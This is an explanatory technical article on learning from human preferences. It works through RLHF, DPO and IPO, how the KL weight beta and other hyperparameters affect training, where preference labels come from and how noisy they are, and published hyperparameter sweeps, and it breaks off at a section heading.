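# Learning from human preferences: sensitivity to tuning parameters and automatic generation of preference labels

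## How models learn from preferences, and what has to be set

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a model on comparisons. A developer who cannot write down what makes an answer good, or a robot's gait natural, can still show people two attempts, ask which is better, and train the model on many such judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to models that summarise text, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it famous. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (September 2026 edition), Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

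Before training begins, the developer has to set the tuning parameters, or hyperparameters, which are numbers that training depends on but does not learn. A person or an automated system also has to supply the preference labels. People are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another.

### One pair of answers, step by step

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made such a model for InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers had written (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). This becomes the reference model, which stays fixed so that changes in later steps can be measured against it.

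The next step is to collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

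To learn from it, a developer needs an assumption about how choices relate to quality. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. Nobody observes these numbers; they stand for how good each answer is in the eyes of the people judging. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

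Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s is the noise scale, the first tuning parameter. With s = 1, the formula gives σ(1.5), so 82% of verdicts should favour the Ramaphosa answer. The figure drops to 62% with s = 3 and rises to 95% with s = 0.5. The usual formula for language models leaves s out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Only the difference between rewards matters here. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues note, pairwise labels identify rewards only relative to one another. Doubling both s and every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged. We therefore cannot determine from the labels alone whether someone has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

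The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss, averaged over all labels:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the reward model scores the preferred item in our pair 2.0 and the other 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the preferred item's score up and the other's down.

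Three more tuning parameters enter at this step: the number of labels, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the number of passes over the data. Some can matter much more than others. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% gave similar reward models, while several passes over the data quickly made the model worse at predicting labels it had not seen. Their labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The number of labels can be misleading here, because 36 pairs built from nine answers carry considerably less information than 36 unrelated pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, even one pass was too many, because the same answers kept coming back in different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together solved this problem.

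The third step trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The objective is

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

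In a toy example of this effect, only our two answers exist, with the rewards above, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%.

| Policy (Ramaphosa / Zuma) | Expected reward | KL | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | **1.25** | **1.25** |
| 80% / 20% | 1.70 | 0.19 | 1.68 | **1.51** | 0.74 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.99 | 0.64 | **1.92** | 1.35 | −1.20 |

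Of these three policies, the best at β = 0.1 almost never gives the Zuma answer, the best at β = 1 is the middle one, and the best at β = 5 is the unchanged starting policy. Moving further from the starting policy can be harmful in practice, although it looks harmless in this example because the reward is correct. A real reward model is an estimate, accurate only for answers resembling those in its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason for the penalty, along with keeping the policy's answers varied. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO has its own learning rate and number of passes to set.

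Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to drop the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and they read that solution backwards, writing the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. A leftover term depends only on the question, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

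loss = −log σ(β_DPO × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, and π_ref is the reference model's. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, except that a scaled log-ratio of these two probabilities replaces each score. It trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

Suppose that after some training the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer twice the probability it had at the start, and the Zuma answer half. The two log-ratios differ by log 4, about 1.39. With β_DPO = 1, the implied probability of the observed verdict is 80% and the loss is 0.22, so moving further would reduce the loss only a little. With β_DPO = 0.1, the implied probability is 53% and the loss is 0.63. To reach 80% at that setting, the policy would have to shift the odds between the answers by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million,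 instead of four, so a small coefficient lets it move much further from its starting point.

The noise scale s still affects DPO. Carrying it through the derivation gives β_DPO = β / s, so the two weights are equal only when s = 1. A developer who enters 0.1 when the noise scale is 3 has in effect chosen a KL weight of 0.3. DPO removes PPO's settings, but developers still have to set the coefficient, the learning rate and the number of passes, and obtain the labels, although Rafailov and colleagues advertised it as doing without "significant hyperparameter tuning".

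### Three kinds of weight, and a shortage of letters

The KL weight sets the balance between increasing reward and staying close to the reference model. Two other kinds of weight serve different purposes, and they are easy to confuse.

A loss weight, λ, sets how much one term of the training loss counts relative to another. Training InstructGPT with PPO alone had made it worse at some reading-comprehension tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term for predicting the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 had originally learned from, and gave it a weight of 27.8. They also tested whether raising the KL weight, β, would fix the problem instead. On their smallest model, they raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its default, but the model still did worse on the tests, and the highest values sharply reduced the reward.

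A reward mix weight, w, sets how much one reward signal counts against another. Suppose a full answer to a risky request scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 1 and 2. If the combined reward is w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness, the two tie at w = 0.5. At 0.7 the full answer wins by 2.1 to 1.3, and at 0.3 the refusal wins by 1.7 to 0.9. Changing the mix weight can thus reverse which answer counts as better, whereas changing a KL weight never does. Developers can also set priorities through instructions to labellers instead of a number. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

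Papers use these letters inconsistently, β most of all. Liu and colleagues write the KL weight as τ, rename it β when they reach DPO, and some pages later use β for an annotator's rationality, the inverse of the noise scale. There, a larger β means more reliable labels and has nothing to do with staying near the reference model. The β₁ of 0.9 and β₂ of 0.95 in InstructGPT's appendix are settings for Adam, the routine that computes each adjustment. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the many methods derived from DPO, gives the loss for one called SimPO, in which β multiplies a log-probability divided by the length of the answer and there is no reference model. Another, HyPO, uses λ for the weight on an explicit KL term. γ is a loss weight in InstructGPT but a target margin in SimPO. A value of "β = 0.1" copied from one paper into another method's code may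 therefore control something different.

### Who or what supplies the label

A preference label can come from a person who reads both answers and chooses one. It can also come from a scripted teacher, common in simulated robotics, which is a program that compares two attempts using a reward function the experimenter already knows. The experimenter can make the program err deliberately. An AI judge is a language or vision-language model that receives both answers and returns a verdict. RLHF with such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Sometimes the way a developer produces a pair determines which answer is labelled as better. For example, Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, asking again without that condition, and recording the first poem as the better response to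 the first request. A model trained on a modest set of labelled pairs can also predict the labels of other pairs.

The most obvious reason to use AI instead of people to label preferences is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries of an online post cost $0.67 with a human annotator, who had to read 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words, and $0.06 with a language model. These figures leave out training annotators, paying experts more and setting up the AI judge. The gap has grown since then. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label as of 2026 at about $1 or more, and in some cases above $10 per prompt, compared with less than a cent for AI feedback.

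The price per label understates the burden of collecting preference data. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 by Lambert's account and delivers in weekly batches over about six weeks. Teams often discard much of the early material. Labels work best when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a new model needs new comparisons. Careful judging is also slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two answers, or fewer than nine labels an hour. The questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, so this pace is near the slow end.

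Preference labels from paid workers are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with the researchers on 73% of comparisons, where random clicking would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from haste or oversight rather than a real difference in taste.

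When labellers agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair were equally hard and labellers erred independently, each labeller would be right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect reward model would match a single labeller's choices at that rate. If instead labellers agreed fully on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, no reward model could match more than about 73% of their choices. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4% for labellers whose data it had trained on and 69.6% for others, which is well below the first limit but close to the second.

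The evidence suggests that raters disagree more on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry formula would predict. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that, for both text and speech, human raters agreed more on pairs that AI ratings also separated clearly. Agreement also depends on the kind of question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people and a language model together re-labelled a human-checked dataset, and the new labels matched the originals on 87% of objective items but 77% of subjective ones. This compares two labelling procedures rather than two individuals, but the result fits the same pattern.

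Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and the cheaper AI-made data as low in noise and high in bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not reduce a bias the labels share.

### What it means for a method to be sensitive

Researchers often call a method sensitive to its settings without saying what they measured. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an exact definition. It starts from a score for every setting on every task. Raw scores will not do, because a good score for one simulated robot can be hundreds of times a good score for another, so they rescale: subtract the 5th percentile of all the scores observed on that task, and divide by the distance from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A score near 0 is then poor for that task and a score near 1 very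 good. The sensitivity of a method is

(average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score that any single setting reaches across all tasks)

In the first part, the developer can retune for each task, but in the second, they must use the same setting for all tasks. The difference between the two results measures how much retuning helps.

Here are invented scores for two methods, each with one parameter and two tasks.

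| Setting | Method A, task 1 | Method A, task 2 | Method A, average | Method B, task 1 | Method B, task 2 | Method B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.75** | **0.90** | **0.95** | **0.925** |
| High | 0.20 | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 |

Both methods average 0.925 when tuned separately for each task. Method A does best with a low value on the first task and a high value on the second. Its best single value for both tasks averages 0.75, so its sensitivity is the difference, 0.175. Method B scores very poorly at two of the three settings, but its sensitivity is zero because the middle value is best on both tasks.

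Method B is sensitive in the sense that its score changes steeply with the parameter, but a developer who has found the middle value once can keep using it on new tasks. Method A's best value does not transfer, so each new task requires a new search. A plot of score against the parameter for a single task shows steepness but cannot show this failure to transfer, because with only one task the two parts of the definition are always equal and the sensitivity is zero by construction.

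For preference learning, the "tasks" might be different datasets, base models or sources of labels. A KL weight that works with careful human labels but fails with labels from an AI judge would then raise the sensitivity measure, just as a setting that works for only one robot does.

A method's measured sensitivity depends on choices that a reader needs to know. Adkins and colleagues point out that adding easy tasks, on which every setting does well, can make a method look less sensitive, and that using a coarser grid of settings or rescaling the scores differently can also change the result. Measuring sensitivity also takes a lot of computation. Their study tested variants of PPO with 625 settings on five simulated robots, running each combination 200 times. This took over 4.3 million runs and about four and a half years of GPU time, even though the networks were tiny compared with any language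 model.

Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single parameter adjusted for each task and the other needs dozens. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a count called effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of parameters a developer must retune for each task to keep 95% of the fully tuned score.

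## What theory says about the weight on staying close to the original model

Theory makes more exact predictions about the KL weight β than about any other setting in preference learning. The RLHF objective's solution is a short formula, so we can work out the best policy for any β without training anything.

### The best policy for a given weight

Take a single question, with π(y) and π_ref(y) as before and r(y) for the reward of answer y. The objective is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of

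r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

The square brackets hold the reference probability, scaled up for answers with a high reward. These scaled numbers do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The whole objective then becomes

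β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses the same rearrangement. The policy does not affect the first term. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy.

In the formula, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds against the others by e^(1/β), which is 1.6 at β = 2, 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest score. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse because it leaves no probability for answers that only a minority prefers.

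### One wrong score

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The scores for A and B are correct, but C should score 0. Labellers might have mistaken a confident fabrication for an expert answer.

| β | A | B | C | KL | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
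| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 | 1.06 | **0.38** |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement down the table. The true reward rises at first, because probability moves from A to B as well as to C, and then falls as C takes over. It is highest when β is about 1.1. Below about 0.56, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one.

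If the learned reward is correct and C really is worth 2, the true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.76, 1.06, 1.59 and 2.00 as the weight falls. The smallest weight, β = 0.1, is then the best choice in the table, whereas the error in C's score alone was enough to make it the worst.

The size of the error matters too. If the reward model had scored C at 1 instead of 2, C would only tie with B, and lowering β would raise the true reward towards 0.75 and never reduce it. The harm at low β comes from an overrated answer that gets the highest score. It makes little difference if that answer is rare at the start. If C had started at 0.1% instead of 10%, it would still be 73 times as likely as B at β = 0.1. A language model can produce a vast number of rare answers, and some of them will have scores that are far too high. Researchers have found the same rise and fall in trained models and call it overoptimisation.

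KL divergence is a fairly weak guard against overoptimisation because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Moving all the probability to an answer that started at 0.1% gives a KL divergence of only 6.9. The same move gives a χ² divergence of 999, because χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, replacing KL with χ² gives a method that is provably robust to overoptimisation, unlike standard DPO.

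### From the best policy to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π* and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

We can check this with the table. At β = 1 the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and log Z is 0.77. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives back the scores 0, 1 and 2. Z is easy to compute with three answers, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible answer, and estimating it takes a lot of computation.

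DPO avoids the sum because the term with Z cancels from the difference between two rewards. With noise scale s, the Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((β/s) × Δ)

where Δ = log(π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂))

The margin Δ measures how far the policy's preference between the two answers has shifted since training began. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts it to maximize the probability of the observed verdicts. This gives the loss −log σ(β_DPO × Δ), where β_DPO = β/s.

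Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward function up to a constant for each question, and these constants change neither the labels nor the best policy. In theory, then, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, there are enough of them, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. Raheja and Pochhi point out that this result depends heavily on the last condition. In PPO the KL penalty acts on every update, whereas DPO has no such term, and its tie to the reference model holds only at the optimum.

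### When every label agrees

In DPO that optimum may not exist. Suppose many people label the same pair and 80% of them prefer the first answer. The average loss is lowest where σ(β_DPO × Δ) = 0.8, which puts the margin Δ at 1.4/β_DPO. If 99% prefer it, the margin is 4.6/β_DPO, and at 99.9% it is 6.9/β_DPO. At each of these levels of agreement, a larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. But if everyone prefers the first answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β_DPO, so the policy can always lower it by pushing the rejected answer's probability closer to zero.

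Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) made this weakness central to their case against DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It affects more than the rare pairs on which everyone would agree, because a dataset with one verdict per pair looks unanimous on every pair, even where a second person would have chosen differently. A neural network cannot set each margin separately, so conflicting verdicts on similar pairs will restrain it to some extent, but the loss on any one pair never does. Azar and colleagues also note, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, that the separate reward model, which DPO removes, had itself been a source of restraint.

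The diagnosis uses a more general objective. Let p be the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one drawn from some fixed comparison policy. Training maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence, where Ψ is a function the developer picks. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) leads to the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases this function by 2.3, more than the 1.4 gained by raising p from 50% to 80%. At 100% the function is infinite, so no finite β can offset the gain.

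Azar and colleagues therefore set Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. They call the result identity preference optimisation, or IPO. Take two answers that the comparison policy produces equally often, one of which people always prefer. Counting a draw against itself as half a win, the better answer wins three quarters of the time and the worse one a quarter. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by β gives the margin the policy should reach. The loss is the squared distance from that margin:

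loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds between the answers shift by a factor of about 150 and then stop. If the policy overshoots, the loss rises and pulls it back. At β = 1 the target is 0.5. The IPO weight therefore keeps its meaning even when every label agrees, which the DPO coefficient does not. (Its scale is less dependable. Raheja and Pochhi print a version of the loss with a target of 1/β, twice as far away for the same number.)

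The experimental support came from small constructed problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test, a choice among a few fixed options, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it harms a language model, whose training usually ends long before any probability reaches zero.

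IPO bounds the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this does not bound either probability. In the earlier example with three answers, suppose the labels compare only A and B. A policy that gives A 2%, B 1% and C 97% still favours A over B by two to one, as the reference model does. The margin is therefore zero and the DPO and IPO losses are unchanged, but the KL divergence from the reference model is 2.1. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related theorem. To be sure of finding the best policy, DPO and IPO need labelled data that cover the answers of every policy that training might reach, while PPO needs data that cover only the best policy's answers because it generates its own answers during training.

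### How far training actually moves the policy

The case against DPO concerns where the loss would end up after unlimited training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, asks where a real run stops, and finds that β plays a second part that the derivation leaves out. He writes β for the DPO coefficient. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

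−β × σ(−βΔ)

β appears here twice. Inside the logistic function, it sets how quickly the push on the policy fades as the margin grows. In front, it multiplies the whole push. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ = 0 and the gradient is −β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient. Under SGD, then, a developer who cuts β from 0.1 to 0.01 to give the policy more freedom also makes its first steps ten times smaller.

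Kruzhilov shows that the factor appears for any reasonable assumption about label noise, including the bell curve as well as the logistic curve, and that most methods derived from DPO share it. In IPO, the factor depends on how one writes the loss. The squared distance above has an initial gradient of −1/β, so a small β makes the first steps larger. Multiplying the loss by β² gives the form printed in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback*, which has the same minimum but an initial gradient of −β.

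To find where training stops, Kruzhilov supposes that updates on a pair become negligible once the size of the gradient falls below a tolerance τ. This one number stands for the noise in the gradients, the gradual lowering of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β × σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

Δ_stop = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

The gradient starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. If β is below 2τ, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the gradient starts below the tolerance τ and the policy does not move. As β rises above 2τ, the final margin climbs quickly to a maximum of 0.28/τ at β ≈ 4.6τ, then falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β. The usual account that a smaller β always means more movement therefore applies only when β is above about 4.6τ.

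He tested the prediction with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference labels. He trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.0002 and tried fourteen values of β from 0.0005 to 0.3. The predicted margins here come from the formula with τ = 0.0006, which is close to his own estimate.

| β | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
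|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | **1.00** |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

As β fell from 0.01 to 0.002, the KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as the usual account predicts. At still lower values of β, the divergence fell sharply. A developer who lowered β from 0.002 to 0.0005 to move the policy further from the original model would have got one that had barely changed from it.

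The formula gives an upper bound for a single pair, while the measurements are averages over about 1,900 pairs, so the heights should differ and only the shape tests the theory. The shape fits well around the peak and to the right of it. In the dead zone, the policy can move more than the name suggests. The policy trained at β = 0.001, which is inside the zone, moved further from the reference model than the one trained at β = 0.02, which reached 0.29. Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, which partly explains the good fit. His prediction about the first step has stronger support, because the initial gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

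The peak value of about 0.00275 can't be relied on in another project because it depends on the learning rate. In the model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves both τ and the β at which the peak occurs. A developer can therefore undo much of the effect of lowering β by raising the learning rate. Kruzhilov says this too, and does not claim that DPO's optimum differs from the textbook one.

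The choice of optimiser matters even more. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A constant factor such as β scales both the step and the estimate, so it cancels. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a tiny constant in the denominator, normally 10⁻⁸, outweighs them. Kruzhilov estimates that, early in training, half the step is lost at a β of about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, and at about 0.00001 for Mamba-2 on a noisier dataset. His AdamW runs were consistent with this: policies trained with β at or below one millionth stayed near the reference model, and one trained at 0.001 learned clearly. Developers normally use β values from about 0.01 to 0.2 for DPO, which are roughly a thousand or more times larger than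 both estimates and lie to the right of the peak in his SGD sweep. In everyday use, a smaller β therefore still allows more movement, and the dead zone is a problem mainly for people who train with SGD or search over extremely small values.

Kruzhilov's model also helps to interpret the argument about unanimous labels. The DPO loss has no minimum on pairs with such labels, but every training run still ends at some policy, and β affects which one. So do the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of the run, none of which appears in the formula for the best policy.

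### Why loss values cannot rank the runs

Another of Kruzhilov's findings does affect ordinary practice. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so the loss on held-out pairs can mislead a developer who is choosing between runs of the same model at different values of β. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far, as measured by the margin.

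He produced such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, using β = 0.01 in the first and 0.02 in the second, and doubling the learning rate in the first to compensate. From the end of the first pass over the data, their validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005. By the sixth pass, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.81 per token in one run and 0.28 in the other. He then tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference system. After a correction for answer length, the model that had moved further from the original won 48.6% of comparisons and the other won 62.4%, a difference that was not visible in the loss curves.

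On HelpSteer3, the same construction gave runs whose KL divergence differed about tenfold. On a noisier dataset the losses did differ slightly, by up to 0.03, because the run with the smaller β had not caught up within six passes. Changing the optimiser does not help, because the problem is in the loss. In a set of AdamW runs, the policy that had learned least had the lowest standard validation loss.

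The repair Kruzhilov proposes is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it is zero when the policy has not moved:

centred loss = (1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

For any positive β, the same policy minimizes this loss and the DPO loss, because they differ only by subtracting a constant and dividing by another. The gradient of this loss is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) × log((1 − τ)/τ), so the dead zone and the peak disappear and a smaller β always allows more movement. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes a straight line, −Δ/2, which falls without limit as the margin widens. Kruzhilov treats this linear loss as a limiting case and found it less stable in training.

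Under SGD, the centred loss with learning rate β × η takes exactly the same steps as the ordinary loss with learning rate η. Kruzhilov's experiments support this. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for the ordinary loss and 55.5% for the centred one, and no benchmark showed a statistically significant difference. The centred loss does make it easier to tell settings apart from their training curves. In single runs of three passes with the two UltraFeedback settings, the centred training losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0, whereas the ordinary curves had overlapped. A developer who prefers the ordinary loss can get much the same information by scoring every run with one fixed β, as Kruzhilov does in his plots with β = 1, and by recording the KL divergence.

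All of this comes from one author's experiments on models of up to four billion parameters. He trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The algebra applies to models of any size, but the effects might be larger or smaller in bigger models.

### Which way β points

The DPO loss contains the KL weight and the noise scale only as the ratio β/s, so collecting more labels cannot separate the two. Kruzhilov notes that a sweep over β_DPO cannot separate them either, unless something outside the labels fixes the scale of the rewards.

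RLHF with a separate reward model has the same ambiguity, but it is harder to see. Suppose the noise scale is 2 and the developer fits the reward model with the usual formula, which sets it to 1. The fitted rewards will be half as large as they should be. In the three-answer example the scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1, and training at β = 1 would produce the policy that the table lists under β = 2. So if a developer switches from careful labellers to more erratic ones and keeps the same KL weight, the policy will stay closer to the reference model than the developer intended, though this may be desirable.

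The symbol β stands for a penalty, a noise level and a step size, which helps explain why papers describe its effect in opposite directions. Some of these conflicts are only differences in notation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the standard DPO loss in *SP2DPO*, but they write that larger values of β enforce stronger updates and smaller ones anchor the policy more tightly. This is the reverse of what Rafailov and colleagues say, and a difference in notation does not explain it. *SP2DPO* gives each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3, with the highest values for clear and serious errors. These choices make sense on the noise reading, since a more trustworthy verdict has a smaller s and hence a larger ratio.

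The gradient shows that Rafailov and colleagues are right about where the policy ends up, and that He and colleagues are right about the early steps. At the start of training, the gradient on the margin is ten times as large for a pair with β = 0.3 as for a pair with β = 0.03, but it shrinks faster as the margin grows. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 10, and at a margin of 20 the pair with the smaller β has a gradient about fourteen times as large. Margins above 10 are ordinary, since the average margin exceeded 10 in every run of Kruzhilov's sweep. When all pairs share one β, AdamW further favours the usual reading because it cancels the factor of β in front of the gradient. When each pair has its own β, the factor does not cancel, because AdamW rescales the combined gradient and leaves each pair's share of it unchanged.

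## Tests that vary the settings of language-model training

The formulas for β predict how far a policy will move from its starting point, but not whether its answers will improve. To find out, researchers run sweeps, in which they train the same model many times, changing only a few settings, and score each result. Three large sweeps of preference training appeared in 2025 and 2026. They held different things fixed, which largely explains why they give different impressions of how much β matters.

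### One model family at five sizes

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, mapped DPO's own settings in the most detail. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, to follow instructions, then trained each with DPO on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public set of about 259,000 preference pairs. They tested the same nine settings on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with DPO coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added settings where a model seemed to need a different learning rate, up to a total of 18 for one model. Each run made one pass over the data with AdamW. The project, including follow-up experiments, used nearly 12,000 H100 GPU hours.

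The researchers scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The other seven are static, meaning a program can check the answers, and cover topics such as school mathematics, science and common sense. The researchers compared settings using a measure called regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the comparison and 1 for the worst.

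On the 4B model, sixteen settings differed by up to 295 points of Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. With a gap that size, the best setting would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings lowered the model's rating.

The best learning rate depended on the size of the model and what the developer wanted from it. The rates below are in millionths, and an asterisk marks a best rate that was the highest or lowest tried.

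| Model | Best rate for chat | Best rate for static tests | Best rate for all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8* | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8* | 8* |
| 4B | 0.4* | 2 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4* | 4* | 1 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4* | 0.4 |

For chat, the best rate fell twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. On the static tests, the best rate showed hardly any trend with model size, and for the 8B model it was ten times the best rate for chat. Seven of the fifteen best rates were at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it. The best coefficient may also lie outside the tested range, because 0.01 was best in twelve of the fifteen cases and nobody tried a lower value.

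### Settings that did not carry over

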